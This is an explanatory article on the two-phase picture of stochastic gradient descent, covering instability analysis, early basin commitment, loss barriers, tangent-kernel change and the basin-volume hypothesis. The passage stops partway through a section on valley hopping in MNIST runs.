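# The two-phase picture of stochastic gradient descent: fast descent into a basin, then slow search within it

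## What is the two-phase picture of SGD?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in many small steps, each using a small random sample of the training data. The two-phase picture is a common account of how training proceeds. In a short early phase, the error drops steeply and the weights enter a good region. In a long later phase, the weights wander through that region at nearly constant error and end up somewhere better. Researchers use this picture to explain why trained networks work on data they weren't trained on, and why the randomness in SGD often seems to help.

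### The training step and its noise

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are, averaged over the training examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step against it lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data is expensive, and SGD estimates it from a batch of B randomly drawn examples:

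θ_new = θ − η · (average gradient over the B examples)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the learning rate η sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it randomly at each step, and this random error is called SGD noise. For a batch of size B, the covariance of the batch gradient is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples (a matrix that records how widely they scatter, and in which directions). A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error. Each update then multiplies this error by the learning rate η. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses η/B as the effective strength of the noise, which increases with a larger learning rate or a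 smaller batch.

The noise in a batch gradient can be larger than the signal. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient, over 433 training runs. This ratio can be read as the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large. It reached about a million tokens (word fragments) for language models, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, and hundreds for image generators. A classifier trained on batches of 128 images can therefore spend much of its run taking steps that are mostly noise. These runs used AdamW, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each weight separately, but the batch gradient is noisy in the same way.

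### The loss landscape

If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map with one dimension per weight, the loss gives the height at each point. This surface is the loss landscape, and training is a noisy walk downhill on it. A basin is a low-loss region in which a straight line can join any two trained networks without the loss rising. The barrier between two networks is the highest rise in loss or error along that line, compared with the average of its two ends. When the barrier is about zero, researchers speak of linear mode connectivity, and they usually take it as the test that two networks lie in the same basin. (Many papers say "mode" for basin.)

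Curvature describes how steeply the loss rises around a point. It is usually measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and a solution is flat when these are small. For example, in experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes, Yang and colleagues defined flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues. A known weakness of flatness as a measure is that it can change while the network's predictions stay the same. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down the next layer's by the same factor has this effect.

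Modern networks are usually overparameterized: they have more weights than the data can determine, so many settings fit the training data equally well. The smallest example has two weights. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network that multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b, on data where the target is the input plus random error. The data determine only the product ab, which should be 1. The loss is (ab − 1)² + 1, where the final 1 comes from the random error and no network can remove it. The loss is lowest along the whole curve ab = 1, a hyperbola with two branches. Each branch is a valley floor, a connected set of equally good weights that mathematicians call a manifold of minimizers.

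In the same example, the straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 2 instead of 1, so a barrier of height 1 separates the two solutions. Two solutions on one branch can also have a barrier between them, because the floor is curved. Halfway between (2, ½) and (½, 2), for example, the loss is about 1.32. The barrier between nearby solutions on the curve is almost zero. Two networks can therefore lie on the same valley floor and still have a barrier on the straight line between them.

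### Four separate claims

The two-phase picture bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Fast descent. The loss falls steeply in an early, short part of training.
2. Early commitment. The run settles early on the basin in which it will end, so that different SGD noise from then on no longer changes the basin.
3. Continued movement. The weights keep moving after the loss is low.
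4. Improvement. That movement leads to solutions that do better on new data.

A run can fit some parts of the two-phase picture and not others. In the two-weight example, Arditi and colleagues saw SGD fall quickly onto the curve ab = 1 and then drift slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the points where the gradients of single examples are smallest on average. Predictions did not improve during the drift, because the model multiplies its input by exactly 1 at every point on the curve.

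On MNIST, Yang and colleagues branched off from an SGD run at successive times and continued each branch without noise to see which valley the run was in. Later branches ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a point after which the endpoints hardly changed. In most settings, the run reached that point by the time it reached perfect training accuracy. The run committed to a valley early, as in the two-phase picture. But most of the improvement came before then, while the run could still cross between valleys, rather than during a slow search within one basin.

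Late improvement is most dramatic in grokking, in which a network fits its training data but begins to do well on new data only much later. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) on division modulo 96. The training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network did well on unseen problems only after about 100,000. They interpret this as a rapid phase of curve fitting followed by a slow phase in which the network discards irrelevant detail. The optimizer was again AdamW. Their measurements of accuracy, error and information do not show whether the network stayed in one basin during the long wait.

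### Drift, diffusion and the compression dispute

The idea of two phases is older than deep learning. Chee and Toulis (2017), in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate*, credit Murata (1998) with the division into a transient phase, when SGD approaches the solution, and a stationary phase, when it oscillates around it. For well-behaved problems with one best solution θ*, they cite a bound on the expected squared distance after n steps:

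E‖θₙ − θ*‖² ≤ E‖θ₀ − θ*‖² · e^(−An) + Cη

where A and C are positive constants, and A depends on the learning rate. The first term, the memory of the starting point, dies away exponentially fast. The second stays, and keeps the weights jittering in a region whose radius grows with the square root of the learning rate. Chee and Toulis also tested for the switch by multiplying successive gradients together: during the approach they point roughly the same way and the product tends to be positive, and near the solution it tends to be negative. There is fast descent here and there is continued movement, but the movement goes nowhere, because only one solution exists.

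Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made the idea famous in deep learning with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of at most 12 units, to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. For each layer, they compared the mean of the gradient with its standard deviation across batches. Early in training the mean was much larger, and they called this the drift phase. At about 350 epochs, in runs that lasted thousands, the mean became tiny compared with the fluctuations, and the weights moved almost like particles in a random walk. They called this the diffusion phase.

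Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also made a bolder claim about mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They reported that each layer's information about the correct label rose during drift and that the layers' information about the input fell during diffusion. They called this fall compression and argued that the random walk caused it. In their account, noise spreads the weights as widely as the low training error allows, which erases details of the input that do not matter for the label. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, where a network fits its training data but does badly on new data.

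Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disputed this claim in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The original networks used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with ReLU units, the information about the input rose throughout and no compression appeared. They traced the difference to how the information was measured. The output of a hidden unit is an exact, continuous function of the input, so its true mutual information with the input is generally infinite, and a finite value appears only after the outputs are sorted into bins (30 in the original work). As the weights of a tanh network grow, more outputs fall in the two outermost bins, so the measured information of a single unit falls towards one bit even if the network forgets nothing about the input.

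Two further experiments were evidence against the causal story. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no SGD noise, produced compression in tanh networks much as SGD did. Compression also did not track performance. Tanh networks trained on 30 percent of the data compressed and overfitted, while simple linear networks did well on new data without compressing.

Saxe and colleagues did find the two gradient phases in every setting they examined, including ReLU networks, linear networks and networks trained on MNIST. The ratio of the gradient's mean to its spread switched from high to low. They explained that weights start small and must all grow, so the gradients of different examples point in a consistent direction at first. Near a minimum the average gradient goes to zero, but the gradients of single examples still differ, so the spread does not vanish. The ratio should therefore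 fall whenever noisy training gets near a minimum. The fall is good evidence of fast descent followed by a period in which noise dominates, but it is not evidence that this period makes the network better.

Later findings on whether networks compress are mixed. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the argument that diffusion causes compression, whereas *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) concludes from later research that compression is not universal. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also lists cases where it occurs, including ReLU networks on tasks that mix relevant with irrelevant information and the image classifier VGG16. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues found expansion followed by compression in the OLMo2 language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the 1-billion-parameter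 model did not go on to compress. Finding compression in a network does not establish that SGD noise produced it, and the full-batch runs of Saxe and colleagues test that more directly.

The terms have outlasted the dispute, with some variation. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) gives "search" and "convergence" as other names for the phases. *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* (2025), on networks that solve differential equations, adds a transition stage between fitting and diffusion.

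### The picture in its plain form

The two-phase picture does not require compression, and many people who hold it now think the slow phase finds flat solutions instead. Beren Millidge described this version in a July 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong about why deep learning works. He argues that very high-dimensional landscapes contain almost no local minima where SGD could get stuck, so training reaches a region of very low loss. In his account, that region is a connected set of solutions if the network is overparameterized, and the network then "slowly and uniformly diffuses across it". Because flat regions occupy vastly more volume than sharp ones, the run spends most of its time in them, and Millidge expects flat solutions to do better on new data. He also expects an unlucky run that lands on a poor solution to improve if training continues long enough, and he explains grokking the same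 way.

He labelled the essay "Pretty uncertain", and its assumptions are strong. The argument treats SGD noise as equally strong in every direction, whereas Yang and colleagues describe it as aligned with the Hessian, and so stronger along steep directions than along flat ones. The argument is also hard to reconcile with early commitment, because if a run can reach every part of the low-loss set given enough time, where it first lands affects only how long the search takes.

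Whether SGD drifts towards flatness depends on the problem. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) gives a toy example with two weights in which SGD reaches the valley floor and then moves towards flatter points on it. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model exactly and finds that SGD can move along the floor towards sharper solutions, without limit, even though much flatter ones fit the data equally well.

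## How early in training is the final basin fixed?

To test whether a run has settled on its basin by a certain step, researchers can make two copies of the network at that step and train each on the remaining data in a different random order. If the run has settled, the copies should end in the same basin. Otherwise, they can end in different basins with a barrier between them.

### Instability analysis

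Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this prediction into a procedure called instability analysis:

1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end with different SGD noise, meaning a different order of the training images and different random alterations of them.
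4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two finished networks.

Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier in classification error using 30 evenly spaced points on the line. For each network and each k, they averaged nine results, from three runs on each of three random initializations. They called a network stable when the average barrier was below 2 percentage points. This margin allows for measurement noise and matches the small rises in error that earlier researchers had found along curved low-error paths between trained networks.

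With k = 0, the copies share their initial weights and differ only in their SGD noise. Only LeNet, a small network for the MNIST digits, was stable from this point, with its error rising by less than one percentage point along the line. For every other network, including ResNet-20, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20 sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, so random guessing gives an error of 90%. Its test error after training is 8.3%, so the barrier was about 80 points high. Identical initial weights are therefore not enough to determine the basin.

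The barrier shrank as k increased, and every network became stable well before the end of training. The table gives the commitment times that Frankle and colleagues measured on test images, along with the test error at each of those times and at the end of training. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Commitment time | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
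|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies made later in training have fewer steps left in which to diverge, and this alone might explain why the barrier between them shrinks. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every copy a full training run, however late it was made, and restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, even though the restart returned the copies to the schedule's highest learning rate, where SGD noise is strongest.

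Frankle and colleagues also compared the copies after every epoch, and generally found no barrier between those made at step 2,000.

The commitment times are less exact than they look. The 2-point margin is nearly a quarter of ResNet-20's final test error, so a stricter margin could give later times. The ImageNet times also depend on which images are used to measure error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step the researchers tried. SGD follows the training loss, so Inception-v3's 16% figure is weak evidence that the run had committed to a basin of that loss.

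### Commitment before low loss

The weights commit to a basin before the error finishes falling, whereas the simple two-phase picture treats the two as a single event. At their commitment times, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 still made three times as many errors on test images as they did at the end of training, and ResNet-50 made more than twice as many. The training error of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 was about as high as their test error at that point, and it later fell to zero. Both networks still had two tenfold cuts in the learning rate ahead, at steps 32,000 and 48,000.

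By the commitment time, ResNet-20 had already made about 80% of its total improvement over random guessing, VGG-16 about 84%, Inception-v3 about 86%, and ResNet-50 only about 59%. Commitment therefore falls within the steep descent, towards its end in most of these networks. At that point the weights are still on a slope above the low-loss region, and different SGD noise leads them from there to the same region.

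After a network commits to a basin, it can also still move far through weight space, and where in the basin it will end is not yet fixed. At their commitment times, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their initial weights than to their final ones, while ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were closer to their final weights. When two copies made at the commitment time were trained to the end, the distance between them was more than half the distance from initial to final weights for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about half for Inception-v3, and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues called these distances remarkably large, since every network on the line between the copies reaches full test accuracy.

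The order of events may differ in other settings. In the MNIST runs of Yang and colleagues, the final basin was fixed later relative to the descent, at around perfect training accuracy, although they used a different test and network.

A run can also reach very low training error and still depend on its starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall size of its random initial weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every run classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the gap essentially unchanged, which suggests that longer training alone does not make up for a poor start. The gap disappeared under a well-tuned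 recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, random alterations of the images, and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The study compared test accuracies and did not measure barriers, so it is evidence about how long the starting point matters but does not identify which basin a run is in.

### Changes in the tangent kernel

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) repeated the copying experiment and also tracked how the network changed. The main runs used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The barrier fell close to zero once copies were made two to five epochs into training, and a closer look at the early epochs narrowed this to two to three. The 2,000 steps that Frankle and colleagues reported for the same network are about five epochs, so the two measurements roughly agree.

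To describe the network's own changes, Fort and colleagues used the tangent kernel. Close to its current weights w₀, a network behaves almost like a linear model of its weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + J(x) · (w − w₀)

Here f(x; w) is the output for an input x, and J(x) lists the derivatives of that output with respect to every weight, taken at w₀. If J(x) never changed, training would amount to fitting a linear model whose input features are these derivatives. The tangent kernel is the table of products

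k(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

for all pairs of training inputs. Each entry describes how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x. A constant kernel means that the network only adjusts how it combines features it already has, while a changing kernel means that it is learning new ones. In theory, an extremely wide network trained with a tiny learning rate keeps its kernel almost constant.

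Fort and colleagues measured how fast the kernel changed by comparing kernels 0.4 epochs apart. The kernel changed quickly at first, slowed over the same few epochs in which the barrier disappeared, and then kept changing at a low rate that was clearly above zero. Training recipes usually cut the learning rate partway through, which could slow the kernel by itself, but Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate.

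To test how good the kernel was at different times, they trained the network normally up to epoch t, then replaced it with its linear model and trained only that. The linear model from epoch 3 or 4 had at most a third of the error of the linear model from initialization. To match the fully trained network, the linear model had to be taken from epoch 30 to 90 of a 200-epoch run, or 15% to 45% of the way through training. The network thus kept learning useful features for at least ten times as long as it took to settle on a basin.

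Fort and colleagues also trained the ordinary network with a very low learning rate from epoch t on. When t was in the first few epochs, this network did better than the linear model. The advantage vanished together with the barrier, so once the basin was settled, the two performed about equally well. The improvement that ordinary training still made between the first few epochs and epochs 30 to 90 depended on larger steps.

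Fort and colleagues found that, after the barrier had disappeared, the later the copies were made, the more similar their final predictions were. They measured the disagreement between copies relative to the amount expected from two unrelated classifiers with the same error rates. Frankle and colleagues had counted the test images that two finished copies classified differently, and in their full networks this count showed no relation to the commitment time. The evidence that early commitment also narrows the predictions is therefore mixed.

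In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the kernel's slow later movement by measuring its distance from the kernel at a reference step, such as step 2,000 or 4,000. The distance rose at first and then stayed nearly constant. They concluded that the kernel keeps changing but stays within a narrow cone of directions. These changes still affected performance. When the researchers switched from ordinary to linear training at step t and continued to step 10,000, test accuracy generally rose with t, especially after step 2,000.

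### The effect of a single changed weight

In instability analysis, the copies receive different noise at every step after the split. A barrier between them could arise because many small differences add up, or because the network is so sensitive at the moment of copying that almost any difference would make the copies diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated these two explanations. They trained both copies on identical batches with identical image alterations, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results. The only difference was one small change to the weights of one copy at a chosen step. Without this change, the copies finished identical.

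They expressed the size of each change as a percentage of the overall size of the network's initial weights. One kind of change follows the gradient of a random batch, much like an extra training step, and the other is random noise spread over all directions. The barrier here is the rise in training loss, measured at 11 points on the line.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, changing the initialization by 0.01% was enough to produce a large loss barrier between the changed and unchanged networks at the end of training. Kwok and colleagues then changed fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single one was enough. That change is well below the rounding variations that ordinary hardware introduces between runs, so two runs with the same random seed could end in different basins because of rounding alone.

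The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Stability kept growing for the rest of the run. After half of training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. The transition is gradual, so a commitment time marks when a run becomes stable to a particular amount of disturbance. It makes sense that 0.5% is earlier than the 3% that Frankle and colleagues reported for ResNet-20, because continuing noise disturbs the copies at every step, not just once. Kwok and colleagues compared the two methods and found that a single change gives a lower bound on the barrier from continuing noise.

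Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a change of size 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, a significant barrier appeared only if they made the change by about step 2,500. For ResNet-20, the cutoff fell between steps 100 and 500. Frankle and colleagues had found the opposite order, with VGG-16 settling first. When the basin is fixed thus depends on the training recipe and the test, but all three groups found that it happens early in the run.

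Researchers often call the early period chaotic, by analogy with systems such as the weather. The analogy is loose, because small differences in a simple chaotic system grow exponentially with time, whereas Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training.

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the barriers arise because the copies learn the same thing with their hidden units in a different order. Reordering a layer's units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. When they used a matching algorithm to line up the units of the two copies, the barriers did not shrink. A better algorithm might still find a match, but they consider this unlikely. The copies also differed in the activity of their last hidden layers, which reordering cannot explain.

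#### Width, depth and warm-up

The training recipe changes how sensitive a network is at the start. Kwok and colleagues compared several settings on CIFAR-10:

- A shallower and wider network, ResNet-8, with a similar number of weights, was the most stable of the single changes. They suggest that wide networks are closer to the theoretical case in which the tangent kernel stays constant.
- A longer warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from a small value to its full size, also made training more stable. They extended it from 2% to 20% of the run.
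- Combining the two helped more than either alone, but barriers remained for changes made at initialization.
- The optimizer Adam made training less stable than SGD did.

Both copies in these experiments had the same noise, so a longer warm-up must have helped by reducing how strongly training amplifies an existing difference. The study's main text describes larger batches as stabilizing and weight decay as destabilizing, but its appendix describes the reverse. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) lists large batches and small learning rates among the conditions that counteract the effects of SGD noise, which agrees with the main text on batch size.

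### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Many networks are fine-tuned, meaning that their training starts from the weights of a network already trained on another task. If long training makes a network stable, fine-tuned copies should end in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues largely confirmed this for image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 from points 30% and 100% of the way through the original training. With changes of up to 1%, the barrier was 0.00 in all 18 combinations of starting point, timing and size. Despite the zero barrier, the finished copies were not close together, with distances of 38 to 42 between them in weight space. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the highest barrier was 0.01. When fine-tuning started only 0.24% of the way through the original training, the barriers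 resembled those of training from scratch.

More pretraining did not always make networks more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100. One had trained on a large version of ImageNet, and another of the same size had also trained on the standard version. The second model's barriers were about ten times as high.

Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining can also reduce stability in language models. They used MultiBERT, a family of language models with published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on several tasks. The most heavily trained checkpoint produced the highest barriers on two of them, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another. More pretraining also reduced stability in some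 cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems, starting from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.

Kwok and colleagues suspect that the most heavily trained models had fitted their original data too closely and become brittle. On the question-answering task, however, the less stable 2-million-step checkpoint reached 91% test accuracy after fine-tuning, against 84% for the 20,000-step checkpoint. Fine-tuning also changes the training data, and therefore the loss landscape, so a run that has settled on a basin for one task may not have settled on one for the next.

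### Language models trained from scratch

The clearest estimates of when the final basin is fixed come from image classifiers. Two recent studies of language models looked for a similar point in the predictions of copied networks, and neither found a simple early switch.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small transformers that predict text one byte at a time. They copied a model partway through training and let the copies continue on the same remaining data in different orders. They then measured how much the copies' predictions differed, as a share of the difference between models trained separately from the start. The share of this variety that the copies had lost followed

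lost share ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies had in common. The formula gives a loss of about 8% when the copies share the first 0.5% of training, 34% when they share an eighth and 63% when they share half. Nothing in this smooth curve marks a particular commitment time. Two networks in the same basin can still make different predictions, however, so a gradual loss of variety is compatible with an early choice of basin.

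Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, applied a test like that of Kwok and colleagues to a language model with 77 million weights, trained with AdamW for 5,000 steps. They changed the weights by a relative amount of 10⁻⁵, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches. Among the steps they tested, the model was most sensitive to a change at step 2,000. A thousand steps after that change, the copies' most likely next token differed in about 27% of cases, although their average losses differed by at most 0.06. After a change at step 4,000, the figure was 1 to 1.5%. In two repetitions with other random seeds, the most sensitive points were steps 1,500 and 3,500.

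As in the image classifiers, these runs were stable late in training, but the sensitive period lasted much longer than the first few percent of training. The experiment also shows that a smooth loss curve cannot reveal when a run has settled, because copies with nearly the same loss disagreed on a quarter of their predictions. Neither study measured the barrier between its copies, so it is unclear whether the disagreeing models were in different basins.

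## What decides which basin SGD ends in, and why does it stay there?

A large network has many low-loss basins, and a run usually settles into one of them early. Researchers have two main explanations for which one. The volume explanation is that flat basins fill far more of weight space than sharp ones, so a run is more likely to land in a flat one. The noise explanation is that SGD noise drives the weights out of sharp basins more easily than out of flat ones, so a run that can still change basins tends to end in a flat one. Learning rate and batch size should matter a great deal if the noise explanation is right, and much less if the volume explanation is.

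### The volume of a basin

Close to a minimum, the loss rises by about ½(λ₁x₁² + … + λ_d x_d²). Here d is the number of weights, λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the Hessian, and xᵢ is the distance moved along the matching direction. The points where the loss has risen by less than ε form an ellipsoid with a radius of √(2ε/λᵢ) in direction i. Its volume is proportional to the product of the radii:

V ∝ ε^(d/2) / (√λ₁ · √λ₂ · … · √λ_d)

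Small differences in curvature compound over many directions. If one basin has 1% less curvature than another in each of 1,000 directions and is otherwise the same, its radius in each of those directions is about half a percent longer, and its volume is 0.99^(−500), or about 152, times as large. A basin twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. Modern networks have millions of weights, so the volumes of flat and sharp basins can differ by enormous factors.

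The formula fails when an eigenvalue is zero, because the radius in that direction becomes infinite. Overparameterized networks have many such directions. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) proves that, under certain geometric conditions, the Hessian at a point where the loss is exactly zero has one positive eigenvalue for each training example, and all the others are zero. A network with a million weights that fits 10,000 examples exactly would then have 990,000 zero eigenvalues. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar pattern in trained networks, with most eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger. Some were slightly negative even after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so a trained network may not be at a local minimum.

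One way around the infinite volume is to leave out the zero eigenvalues, as Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) do in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. This amounts to measuring the cross-section of a valley instead of its whole volume, but the result still depends on how the network stores a function. For example, replacing a hidden unit with two copies that share its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's predictions, however the copies divide those weights. By the paper's formula, an even split leaves the cross-section unchanged, but a split of 90% to 10% shrinks it by about 22%.

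*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead weights each point by how likely a random draw of the weights is to land there, which keeps the total volume finite. By this measure, the volume around a language model's weights shrinks during training.

Fan and colleagues estimated basin volumes by moving a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and recording how far they could move in each direction before the training loss reached 0.1. This method covers only the part of a basin that straight lines from the trained network can reach, and a single unusually flat direction can dominate the estimate. The differences between basins appeared to be much larger than these errors.

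Their results suggest that volume affects which solutions training finds. Networks trained with extra, wrongly labeled examples still fitted the original data, but they had much smaller basins and did badly on new data. On image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with extra, correctly labeled examples also had small basins in the loss landscape of the smaller dataset, yet they did far better on new data than networks trained only on the smaller dataset. The small volume of these basins could explain why training on little data does not find them. Networks in larger basins therefore do not always do better on new data.

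Basin volume did not always predict where training ended. Networks trained to separate points on a spiral or do modular arithmetic sometimes ended in smaller basins than networks trained on more data. During grokking on modular arithmetic, the volume fell steadily as the network moved from a flat solution to a sharp one. Under Millidge's account of grokking, in which the weights slowly diffuse into flatter regions, the volume should have risen.

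### Does SGD choose solutions in proportion to their volume?

The best-known evidence for the volume explanation compares SGD with random guessing. Guessing here means drawing all of a network's weights at random and keeping the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. Repeating this many times gives samples from a Bayesian posterior. How often a set of predictions appears among these samples depends on the volume of weights that produce it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* whether SGD produces the same predictions with the same frequencies.

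In their main experiment, they trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. Each network began from a different random start and stopped training after the first epoch in which it classified all the training images correctly. They then recorded each network's predictions on 100 test images, which allow 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of answers, and counted how often each list appeared. Random guessing would have taken far too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a randomly drawn network exactly when the network is infinitely wide.

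The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. Their samples had 913 lists in common, which accounted for 99.96% of the Gaussian process's probability and 97.7% of SGD's. The same few tens of lists made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these lists usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average list has a probability of only about 10^−30.

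Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on clothing images and with a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that SGD finds solutions that work on new data mainly because of the network's architecture, and that the optimizer, learning rate and batch size have a smaller effect.

Several features of the experiment limit this conclusion. It used two classes and at most 100 test examples, because the number of possible lists grows too fast for larger tests. The Gaussian process also only approximates real networks. More importantly for the two-phase picture, the experiment compared predictions, and networks in many separate basins can make the same predictions, so the agreement does not show which basin a run ended in or how flat it was.

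The volume argument also needs to explain why a short run would tend to end in large-volume solutions. Real runs are too short to reach equilibrium, the state in which SGD no longer depends on its starting point and could visit each part of the low-loss region in proportion to its volume. Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs as soon as the networks fitted the training data, and in the low-learning-rate runs of Das and colleagues, the effect of the initial weights persisted for 5,000 epochs. A more plausible explanation is that large-volume solutions also attract training from a large share of starting points. The random choice of starting point would then be enough to make SGD reach them more often, without any slow search.

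Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the volumes more directly. Earlier tests had given conflicting results. Random guessing on at most 32 training examples gave much worse networks than SGD, but in a test with much more data, the most common solutions were often as good as those from SGD or better. Pakman and colleagues covered the range of training set sizes in between, using networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1.

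They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps adjusting its estimates so that it visits every combination about equally often. They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images with that of gradient-trained networks. The table gives test accuracies for their base network on MNIST.

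| Training images | Typical setting that fits the data | Gradient training, small batches | Gradient training, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The advantage of small-batch training over a typical solution shrank from 27 points to 7. It shrank between 30 and 300 images in all six combinations of network and dataset, but grew slightly between 300 and 600 in three of them. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the data increase. Full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of 18 comparisons, although many of the differences were within the variation between runs. SGD noise is therefore probably not what made gradient training better than random guessing here.

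The answer may also depend on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep compared with its width, but fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, where gradient descent is necessary for good performance on new data.

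### Hopping between valleys, then freezing

Yang and colleagues used MNIST to show how an SGD run moves between basins before it settles, which we cannot learn by counting solutions. They trained with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50. They then continued copies of the run from successive times using full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and goes down into the valley it is already in.

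Later copies had flatter valleys and lower test loss on average over 20 repeats. Some of the flatness came from the rescaling of ReLU layers during the continuation, but this affected all the copies similarly, so it does not explain why the later ones were flatter.

To decide when the run had stopped changing valleys, Yang and colleagues compared the mistakes of the copies. If Eᵢ is the set of test images that copy i misclassifies, the similarity of two copies is

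similarity(i, j) = (number of images in both Eᵢ and Eⱼ) / (number of images in either)

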